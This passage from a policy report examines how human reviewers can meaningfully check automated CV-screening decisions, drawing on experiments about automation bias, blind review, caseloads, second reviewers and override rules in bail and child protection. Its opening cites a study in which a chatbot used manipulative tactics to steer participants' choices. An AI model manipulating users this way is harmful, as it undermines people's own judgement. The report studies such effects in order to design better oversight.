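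Requiring people to write something has weaker support. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. Without intervention, participants followed 72% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. When the warning also required a written response, participants followed 63%, which was not significantly different from either 72% or 54%. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect.

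A chatbot's sales tactics are very different from CV screening, and a study of 150 people in five groups could easily miss a modest effect. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, a more serious kind of judgement, in which none of the three forcing designs reduced bias from AI recommendations. A written reason is still useful to an applicant who asks why she was rejected.

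### Judging first, then seeing the output

Agudo and colleagues test the effect of order most directly. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three invented criminal cases and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The AI's assessment was right in the first two cases and contradicted the statements in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the assessment, and the other judged it afterwards.

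In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. The first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step.

Few people adopted the AI's verdict outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 ended with the correct answer and 10 with the AI's answer. The other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. An employer that lets reviewers mark an applicant "amber" gives them the same way to avoid a firm verdict.

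A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Those who judged first again made better judgements before they saw the AI's wrong assessments. After seeing them, 31% were correct in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of the AI-first group. The participants were not judges or officials. The statements were deliberately clear, which makes the result more worrying, because people gave up answers they could easily reach alone.

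Some evidence suggests that judging before seeing an algorithm's output can help. Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were the most accurate. But a regulator can't assume that the benefit lasts once the reviewer sees the output.

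*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists' final estimates gave roughly equal weight to their own independent assessment and the AI's advice, whether or not the advice was an improvement. The advice seemed to have more influence under time pressure. Suppose a recruiter gives an applicant 70 points, the tool gives 40 and the pass mark is 60. If she averages the two scores, the applicant gets 55 and she rejects someone she would have interviewed.

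Showing the reviewer the score after she has recorded her judgement has little benefit for applicants below the pass mark. If she has recorded "reject", she already agrees with the tool. If she has recorded "interview", the score can only push her towards a rejection. That may correct an overgenerous judgement, but it may also undo the kind of correction the review is meant to make.

Showing the AI's output only when the reviewer disagrees with it doesn't avoid this problem, because those are the cases in which the reviewer may have caught an error. It works better for recommendations to invite a candidate, where a reviewer's "reject" would trigger a second look. Agudo and colleagues propose, but did not test, an arrangement in which the person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee settles any differences.

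### When judging first fails

People can stick to their own first view as well as to a tool's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which someone's initial answer differed from the AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. Someone with an even chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. This held after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right, so accuracy alone does not explain the pattern. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

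A firm first view helps a reviewer when the tool is wrong but does harm when the tool is right. In Cecil and colleagues' experiment, the HR employees were less accurate than the advice they received (68% compared with 75%). On those figures, a review with the advice hidden is worthwhile only if a false rejection does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a needless interview, even before counting the time the review takes. An employer whose reviewers are much less accurate than its tool would need a higher ratio, and should probably train or replace them before giving them more independence.

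Judging first can also double the reading time. At five minutes each, reading 10,000 applications takes 833 hours, and rereading them all after the scores appear would bring the total to 1,667. Reviewers could save time by rereading only the applications on which they and the tool disagree. If the tool and a trained reviewer each pass half of the applicants, and their scores correlate at 0.60, as in the research that Campion reviewed, they would disagree on three applicants in ten. Rereading those applications would add 250 hours.

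Some reviewers would avoid the extra work by recording "reject" for everyone and then changing the decision when the score is high. The records would show a judgement before each score, even though the reviewer hadn't made one. Very short reading times could reveal this.

Hiding the score may also fail to hide the recommendation. If an employer gives a reviewer only the applications below the pass mark, as in the five-line routine near the start, she knows that the tool rejected them all. To judge independently, she needs a mix of applications from above and below the mark. Adding one application above the mark for every three below it would increase her reading by a third.

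### A clause for hiring

A regulator could adopt the following wording for applications that a routine sends to a reviewer:

> The reviewer must read the application and record "interview" or "reject", with a job-related reason, before seeing any score, rank, colour or other recommendation about that applicant. The employer must give the reviewer enough applications with each recommendation that the reviewer cannot infer the system's output. If the reviewer records "interview", the employer may reject the applicant at this stage only after a second reviewer, who has seen neither the first judgement nor the system's output, has recorded "reject".

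The support for these words is uneven:

- **"Read the application"** rests on the correlation between checking and better choices in Kupfer and colleagues' dashboard experiment, and on the legal tests in the UK and California, which a reviewer can't meet by looking only at a score.
- **"Record 'interview' or 'reject'"** removes the middle option that many of Agudo and colleagues' participants chose after seeing wrong advice. Nobody has tested whether a choice of two would have kept them at the right answer.
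- **"With a reason related to the job"** has the weakest support as a way to improve judgement. It is there for applicants and inspectors, and a short reason is enough.
- **"Before seeing"** has the best support. Both of Agudo and colleagues' experiments found better judgements before wrong advice than after it, and HR employees judged CVs more accurately without advice than with wrong advice. It also produces the kind of evidence that Colorado's rules let employers use to show independent judgement.
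- **"Any score, rank, colour or other recommendation"** is broad because people have followed picks in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, verdicts in the guilt experiments and percentages in the pathology study. Colours have no separate test here, but a red rating is a verdict in another form.
- **"Mix in enough applications"** follows from the logic of hiding the output. No experiment cited here tests it, and the right proportion is unknown.
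- **"A second reviewer"** adapts Agudo and colleagues' untested proposal. If a tool rejects 5,000 of 10,000 applicants and reviewers disagree about 30% of those, second readings of all 1,500 would take 125 hours. An employer could avoid them by interviewing those applicants.

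## Choosing the reviewer and giving them time and authority

Even if a routine requires someone to read an application before seeing the score, an employer can assign a reviewer who doesn't know the work, can't change the result, or has only 20 seconds per file. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". To prevent it, a routine has to specify what the reviewer must know about the job, how she learns about the tool's failures, and how many cases she handles. It also has to give her the power to change the result, protection from reprisal, and independence from whoever bought or set up the tool.

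### The EDPS checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making* in May 2026 to help EU institutions assess themselves. The checklist covers most of these conditions, but the EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance assessment tool. A private employer can borrow from it but can't offer a completed copy as proof of legal compliance.

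| Condition | What the checklist asks for | What an inspector could check | What the records can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A current list of the skills each role needs | The reviewer's background against the list | That she recognises a good applicant |
| Training | Mandatory training that includes known failures | Attendance and the cases used | That she no longer trusts the tool too much |
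| Power to change the result | A job description that mentions overriding, and a record of every override | Both documents | That she feels free to override |
| Protection from reprisal | A formal way to halt the system without adverse consequences | Whether it exists and who has used it | That nobody will hold it against her |
| Independence from the buyer | Nothing | | |
| Caseload | A maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during review | The quota and the number of files closed | That the quota leaves enough time |

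The checklist also asks for a defined sampling rate when auditors review past decisions, and gives 10% as an example. A rate like this is easy to verify because, if a tool rejected 760 applicants, an auditor could expect to find about 76 rechecked rejections.

The checklist's headings are closer to aspirations than requirements, such as treating oversight as "a safeguard, not a formality" and giving reviewers "realistic timeframes". The items beneath them are more concrete, but the EDPS doesn't say how many cases a quota should allow, so an institution could set a quota of 1,000 files a shift and still meet the item on quotas.

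### Knowledge of the job and training on failures

Reviewers who know the field seem to follow wrong advice less often. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. All four studies that didn't find it gave experts a task that matched their work. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Another three of the nine tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias.

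The survey suggests that online workers may have had no reason to check carefully, so its comparison doesn't separate knowledge from motivation. Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), on which the checklist draws, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and were less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. Wrong suggestions also made the HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiment less accurate when they assessed CVs.

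Knowledge of the job is probably more useful to a hiring reviewer than knowledge of recruitment in general. If the tool marks down a nurse for a foreign qualification that is equivalent to the local one, a reviewer who doesn't know the two are equivalent will repeat the mistake.

The evidence on training is more limited. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, then saw advice that sometimes contradicted it. The cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. But the cadets were no more willing to accept correct advice, and they differ from the public in many ways besides their training. The process-control experiments and Dell'Acqua's recruitment study, described earlier, provide better support for training on failures, since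 people who had seen a system fail used it more critically.

An employer will struggle to find real failures to use in training, but it can create examples by altering the tool's output for strong applications, for instance by deleting a qualification that the CV clearly lists. The EDPS adds that organisations should re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make the old training obsolete. It also recommends periodically testing reviewers without the system, which would show whether their own judgements have moved closer to its outputs.

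### Power, protection and independence

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories to decide how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

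A line in a job description would not have fixed either case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a more useful condition, that overriding the AI must not hurt the careers of reviewers who are judged on throughput. If a recruiter's bonus depends on how many files she closes per hour, she loses money whenever she reads one carefully. An inspector can check for this by reading the bonus formula, which is more informative than asking her whether she feels free to disagree.

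The checklist has no item on whether the reviewer is independent of whoever bought or configured the tool. This is a serious gap for hiring, where the manager who reviews the scores has often set the weights behind them. An HR director who bought the software to save time has an interest in seeing few overrides. Someone enthusiastic about the tool may also be a poor choice of reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants corrected fewer errors if they had more favourable attitudes to AI or if corrections took extra effort.

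A separate reporting line may not be enough, because the reviewer and the software's buyer still work for the same employer. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

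Independence also conflicts with knowledge of the job, since the hiring manager usually knows it best. One reasonable split is for the manager to choose among the applicants who pass the tool's screening and for a recruiter to review the rejections. The recruiter would know the work but have had no part in buying or configuring the tool. None of the studies here tests whether this split helps reviewers catch more errors.

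### Time per case

Suppose a tool rejects 760 applicants and the employer assigns one reviewer to check them. The work takes about 51 hours at four minutes per applicant, or about 4 hours at 20 seconds each.

If the rule requires only that a trained person with authority review every rejection, both versions comply. The employer can produce the reviewer's name, her training certificate and 760 decisions recorded in a single afternoon before the emails went out. The rule also has to limit the caseload. A limit of 60 files per shift would allow four minutes per file over four hours and spread the 760 files over 13 shifts.

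The best evidence that time changes decisions comes from human review without AI. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied 1.4 million US patent applications. Examiners get less time per application as they are promoted to higher pay grades. For applications in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their promotions and, after allowing for experience, found that halving the time raised the share of applications granted by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions, and the additional patents seemed to be of lower quality.

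An examiner must grant a patent unless they can set out a reason for refusal, so examiners short of time tended to grant by default. In automated screening, the default is the tool's recommendation, so a hurried reviewer would probably let a rejection stand. The comparison has limits, because examiners promoted to the most senior grades are also supervised less, and even a rushed examiner has hours to reach a decision, while a recruiter has minutes.

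*Queue & AI* (2026) models why even a conscientious reviewer checks less when she is busy. She glances at each AI draft, estimates how likely it is to contain an error, and checks it properly only if the risk seems high enough. As the queue grows, each minute she spends on one case delays more of the others, so she raises her threshold. In the earlier cost rule, this means a higher *T*, the cost of her time.

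Experiments partly support this. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays and noticed fewer failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. That is discouraging for hiring, where a tool that overlooks a qualification gives no sign of the error. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that earlier studies had mixed results on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, more deliberation by recruiters on a Danish job portal was associated with candidate lists that were fairer by gender.

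None of this shows that four minutes is the right figure. Cecil and colleagues gave their HR employees only 45 seconds per CV and did not test four minutes. A regulator could set a provisional ceiling and revise it after testing. Some reviewers will probably leave a file open while they do something else, so a long reading time is weaker evidence of a real review than a very short one is of a token review.

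### Two reviewers

EU law requires a second reviewer in one case, remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so some of the uses where a false match would do most harm are exempt.

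For these systems, the draft European standard has a clause on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", according to DIN's table of contents. Hiring has no equivalent, although the EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights.

A simple calculation shows why independence is worth protecting. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 100 good applicants, and an applicant gets an interview if either of two reviewers says so. The individual catch rates below come from HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' study, without advice and with wrong advice.

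| What the two reviewers see | Each catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the output | 68 | 90 |
| Both see it, but miss different applicants by chance | 56 | 81 |
| Both see it, and it misleads both about the same 30 applicants | 56 | 67 |

In the first row, each reviewer misses 32% of the errors, so both miss 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%. In the last row, neither reviewer questions the tool about 30 of the applicants, and each catches 80% of the other 70. The second reviewer then adds only 11 applicants to the first one's 56. The 30 is an assumption, but some overlap is likely when both reviewers see the same misleading score. The 90 in the first row is an upper limit, because two reviewers working independently can still misread the same confusing CV.

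How the employer combines the two verdicts matters just as much. The same HR employees wrongly passed about 32% of unsuitable applicants, so letting either reviewer grant an interview would also pass 54% of the people the tool had rightly rejected. Requiring both to agree would cut that to 10%, but would catch only 46% of the wrong rejections, fewer than one reviewer alone. The clause proposed earlier lets an employer send a reviewer's "interview" verdict to a second person, and an employer who always did so would in effect require both to agree. At the error costs used earlier, a single review done without seeing the tool's output is worth about £22 before counting the reviewer's time. Letting either reviewer grant an interview raises that to £25, and requiring both lowers it to £19.

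Recent experiments on second reviewers have had mixed results. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers who could see the first reader's marks. The first reader was either an AI or another radiologist. Across 1,760 readings, the second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors (48%) and made 68 of 1,314 correct readings wrong (5%). The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

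Second readers also did better when they were told who had made the first reading. The reported correction rate rose from 13.6% of cases to 19.1%, but the study's own counts imply about 12% overall, so the size of the gain is uncertain. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested independence more directly, without AI. People searched blurred images for a rare letter. Individuals found 40% of the targets, and pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 71%. In a second experiment, the second searchers saw marks they believed came from a partner. They spent less time on each image than the first searchers (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but when the marks stopped appearing, the pairs still found 67% of the targets, against 36% for individuals. With about 20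 people in each group, Cymek could easily have missed a modest advantage for hiding the marks.

In an older experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of checking an automated system each found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone, so the pairs did no better than one person. The loss disappeared when they expected feedback on their individual performance. All these tasks differ considerably from a recruiter's work, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks.

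A hiring routine could copy the one in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, where two radiologists read each mammogram separately and saw the AI's result only at a joint meeting about the doubtful cases. Two recruiters would record their verdicts without seeing the AI's score or each other's notes, and the employer would keep each recruiter's results separately.

### Who takes the blame

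Naming a reviewer creates someone to blame, the problem Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", and a more detailed routine could make it worse. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the person followed the instructions. If a recruiter signed 760 rejections in four hours, her signatures would be evidence against her.

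Responsibility should follow authority. The employer, not the recruiter, chose the tool, the quota and the training, and the provider built the software. The EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis after a failure. In this case, investigators would examine why one person had 760 files that afternoon before examining why she missed a good applicant. The time stamps used to identify careless reviewers can also show that an employer gave a reviewer too little time to be careful.

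A written routine could make the employer responsible to the applicant for any wrongful decision, and let the employer recover its losses from the provider if the provider had concealed a fault in the tool. The reviewer would be responsible only for ignoring the routine when she had the time and power to follow it. The applicant would not have to work out who was at fault, though employers and providers would no doubt argue about what counts as a concealed fault.

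An employer should still look at the work of a reviewer it protects from blame, because people in the 2018 experiment checked less when they expected no individual feedback. It can privately tell her how many planted test errors she missed without disciplining her for an honest mistake about a real applicant.

The EDPS also limits how much an organisation should rely on the reviewer. According to its checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not be put into use until the organisation has dealt with the risks. An employer that finds that a quarter of its tool's rejections are wrong should repair or drop the tool before looking for a better reviewer.

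## Rules for overriding the system

A reviewer with enough time and authority still needs to know when she may depart from a recommendation and what she must then do. A routine can use one or more of these five rules.

| Rule | What the reviewer may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | Depart from any recommendation without explaining why | Child-protection teams in a Colorado county |
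| Stated reason | Depart after giving a reason | Bail judges in Kentucky |
| Second signature | Depart if a supervisor approves | The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for its highest scores |
| One direction or score band | Depart only in the applicant's favour, or only near the pass mark | A recruiter who may reinstate applicants but not reject those the tool passed |
| No override | Nothing | Automatic rejection after a "no" to a kill question |

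The law restricts bans on overrides. In the UK, a rejection that the reviewer can't change counts as an automated decision. In the EU, an employer could hardly ban overrides in hiring once the AI Act's oversight duties begin in December 2027.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The best evidence from hiring concerns low-skilled service jobs. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test at 131 locations at different times. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still override its ratings. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it.

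The researchers then measured how often each manager overruled the test. Each time a manager hired someone with a worse colour, they counted one exception for every applicant in the same pool who had a better colour and was rejected. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the pool allowed. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two places, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring the yellow applicant over the two remaining greens makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is one third.

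Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicant pools, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. If managers had been acting on information the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. Managers might have been giving up some job tenure to get more productive workers, but data from the firms that recorded output per hour showed no sign of this. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

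This finding may not carry over to other jobs or tools. Staying in the job is a sensible measure of success where turnover is costly, but a poor one for a graduate scheme or a research post. The test also gave managers information that they would not have had from an application form, whereas a score calculated from a CV uses information they already have. Some of the exceptions may not have been choices, since a green applicant might have taken another job before the manager could hire them.

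### Fixed formulas and overall impressions

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s. A formula, or "mechanical" method, gives each piece of information a fixed weight and adds up the results. In a "holistic" judgement, a person considers the same information and forms an overall impression.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues, combined studies that compared formulas with people's overall impressions of applicants. Formulas predicted job performance with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for overall impressions, even when the people forming the impressions knew the job and the organisation. If an employer accepts the top-scoring half of applicants, and scores and performance follow a bell curve, it would reject about 35 of every 100 applicants who would perform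 in the top half if it used the formula, and about 41 if it used overall impressions.

The comparison holds the information constant, so it is mainly evidence against overriding the tool when a reviewer has the same facts and weighs them differently. It doesn't settle whether she should override it when she has a fact that the formula lacks, which is largely what the later dispute is about. Psychologists building on the work of Paul Meehl, who started the debate, argue that experts contribute information that statistics can't capture, but that a formula should still make the final decision. In one of their two studies, judges' overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of the same judges' smaller judgements.

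For hiring, this suggests asking the reviewer to rate specific things, such as whether a candidate's experience matches the job, and letting a formula combine the ratings. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic and mechanical combination in psychological assessment*, report that existing publications suggest practitioners rarely use this approach, called mechanical combination. People dislike losing control over a decision, and Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *The autonomy‐validity dilemma in mechanical prediction procedures*, looked for a compromise between decision-makers' autonomy and accurate prediction. An override rule is one such compromise, but if it allows unlimited adjustments, the result will again depend on the reviewer's overall impression, which the formula was supposed to replace.

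### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky's legislature is one of the few to have written a decision routine, including its override rule, into law. The state has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In the version that applied from March 2011, a court officer answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the defendant's record, current charge and circumstances. The total score rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). The officer then called a judge, who set bail within minutes.

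From 8 June 2011, House Bill 463 required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason. A few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. The law recommended lenient bail in about 90% of them, while judges had previously granted it in 32%. After the change, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. Judges still departed from the recommendation in more than half of the cases where it applied, so having to give a spoken reason evidently did little to deter them.

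The recommendation still had an effect of its own. Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk, before and after the law. Having a recommendation raised the chance of lenient bail by 6 to 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%. The chance also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges learned almost nothing new about them from the risk level.

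Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the law. The data fit this explanation but can't show what judges were thinking. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* provides related evidence from judges facing re-election. Just before the vote, they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they soon returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more closely out of fear of voters did little for public safety.

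A recruiter has an incentive to follow a hiring tool's recommendations. If she follows the tool and rejects a good applicant, probably nobody will find out, and she can blame the tool if they do. If she overrides it and the applicant performs badly, she is responsible for the mistake. Requiring reasons only for overrides strengthens this incentive by adding work to the decision that already carries more personal risk. Requiring a short reason for every decision avoids this imbalance in work.

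### Release, race and the return to old habits

Bail conditions changed much more than detention did. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases, found only a small increase in releases before trial. Some defendants who got lenient bail under the new law would have paid to leave jail anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased, and judges gradually returned to their earlier bail-setting habits. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) similarly found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

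The evidence on race varies with the comparison used. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that an early version of Albright's work found two reasons why the racial gap widened after the reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Albright's slides also report that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for regional trends. Her findings contradict Albright's less than they seem to, because that adjustment would remove much of the difference between counties and because she measured detention rather than bail conditions.

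A standards body could learn from Kentucky that someone has to keep checking how reviewers use an override rule after the first year, by office as well as by reviewer. If an employer's London office reinstates many applicants and its Leeds office reinstates none, the employer could be treating similar people unequally even if every recruiter is consistent.

### Whether judges' overrides are any good

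*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) developed a way to estimate whether judges were right to override an algorithm's recommendations on detaining defendants, even though courts never learn what detained defendants would have done. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

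A randomised trial found smaller effects from the score itself. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports on a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge received a defendant's risk score. Providing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There was some suggestive evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. But the trial covered only one judge, and judges vary so much that another might have used the score quite differently.

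### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child protection gives a more favourable picture of human discretion. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to Allegheny County's hotline, a worker decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in" the report). In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home reaches 18, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report. The rule applies only to high scores and only to decisions not to investigate, so a worker can investigate a low-scoring family without approval.

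A technical fault then created something close to an experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or, less often, too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports on families already under investigation.

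Workers did use the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its arrival, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for reports whose correct score called for mandatory screening. They also noticed many of its errors:

- Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest.
- When the correct score called for mandatory screening, workers screened in about the same share however low the displayed score was.
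- They screened in 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that carried the label by mistake.

The last result is less impressive than the first two. Workers still sent investigators to more than half of the families with a mistaken label, a higher share than for reports in general. The need for a supervisor's signature may have discouraged them from correcting these errors, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate its effect from other features of the cases. The recalculated score is also only a better estimate of risk, so a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right about the child. The outcomes of investigations do provide some independent support. After an investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of other families in that range.

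Unlike most recruiters, the workers could hear the call and look up the records behind the score, which remained correct even when the tool misread them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether workers hired later would notice as much.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Whether the team could see a family's score was decided at random. Workers were completely free to ignore the score, and they recorded it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

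The researchers measured harm with hospital records from across the state, starting 30 days after the report. The group with scores had about 13 injury-related admissions per 100 children, compared with 17 in the other group. This 21% fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely significant (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

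The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better within each range of scores. They did not do it by following the scores, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool and did not investigate more high-scoring families when they could see the scores. Children they decided not to investigate had fewer harmful hospital visits afterwards than similar children in the group without scores, and investigators found injuries more often among those they did visit.

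The tool's design may explain this. It summarised the family's history with social services but did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. When they had a score, teams wrote more about who had custody, other children in the home, and what had changed since earlier reports. The gains came almost entirely from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers from piecing together the history, so they could concentrate on the current concern.

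They also estimated what a mandatory rule like Allegheny's would have added. Without the tool, children with the top score whom workers did not investigate later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With the tool, the difference was only 0.1, so a rule forcing workers to investigate these families would have prevented little additional harm. The estimate is indirect because no group in the trial had to follow such a rule.

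Some of the trial's other results are less certain. Gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others narrowed by an estimated 50% to 80%, but the change was not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the study reported it as highly significant because of a calculation error in the statistical software. Teams with scores also investigated far fewer low-risk Black children, who had faced unusually high investigation rates, but the trial included only 170 Black children.

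### When an override helps

These studies don't support a single rule for every sector. In Allegheny and Colorado, workers had directly relevant information that the tool lacked or had misread. Many of the hiring managers presumably had extra information too, since they could talk to applicants, but their exceptions still led to worse hires. The success of a small group of bail judges suggests that a reviewer also has to use the extra information, instead of acting on a general preference for a certain kind of person or on her memory of a recent bad case.

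A standard-setter can turn this into a numerical test. Let *q* be the share of overridden recommendations that really were wrong. In the cost rule used earlier, *W* is the cost of letting a wrong recommendation stand, and *R* is the cost of spoiling a right one. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, overrides do more good than harm when

*q* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × *R*, or *q* > *R* / (*W* + *R*)

The earlier example put the cost of losing a good applicant at £200 and the cost of a needless interview at £50. At those costs, a recruiter who reinstates applicants the tool rejected does more good than harm if more than 20% of those she reinstates are good. Rejecting applicants the tool passed does more good than harm only if more than 80% of those she rejects are unsuitable.

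The HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiment judged 68% of applicants correctly without advice. If a quarter of the tool's recommendations to advance applicants and a quarter of its recommendations to reject them are wrong, about 41% of these employees' overrides would be correct, which meets only the lower standard. They should therefore be allowed to reinstate applicants but not to reject more of them at the screening stage.

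An employer can also check reinstatements more easily, because it interviews the people it reinstates. But recruiters can use a one-way rule to favour applicants who resemble them, so the employer has to compare reinstatement rates between groups.

Before choosing a rule for its sector, a regulator could require answers to three questions:

1. **What does the reviewer know that the system doesn't?** The answer should be a list of facts, such as the content of a phone call or the value of a foreign qualification. "Experience" is too vague to count.
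2. **What happens to her if she disagrees and turns out to be wrong?** If she alone takes the blame, she will tend to use what she knows only when it supports the tool.
3. **How often are her overrides right?** The employer should compare that share with *R* / (*W* + *R*), separately for each direction.

A new routine has no record of overrides, so answering the last question requires a trial period or test cases with known answers. The table applies the questions to four kinds of decision. The suggested rules are judgements based on the evidence above, and nobody has compared them directly.

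| Decision | What the reviewer may know beyond the system | Evidence on overrides | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating a report of child abuse | The new allegation, and errors in the recorded history | Mostly favourable | Free discretion, with written notes |
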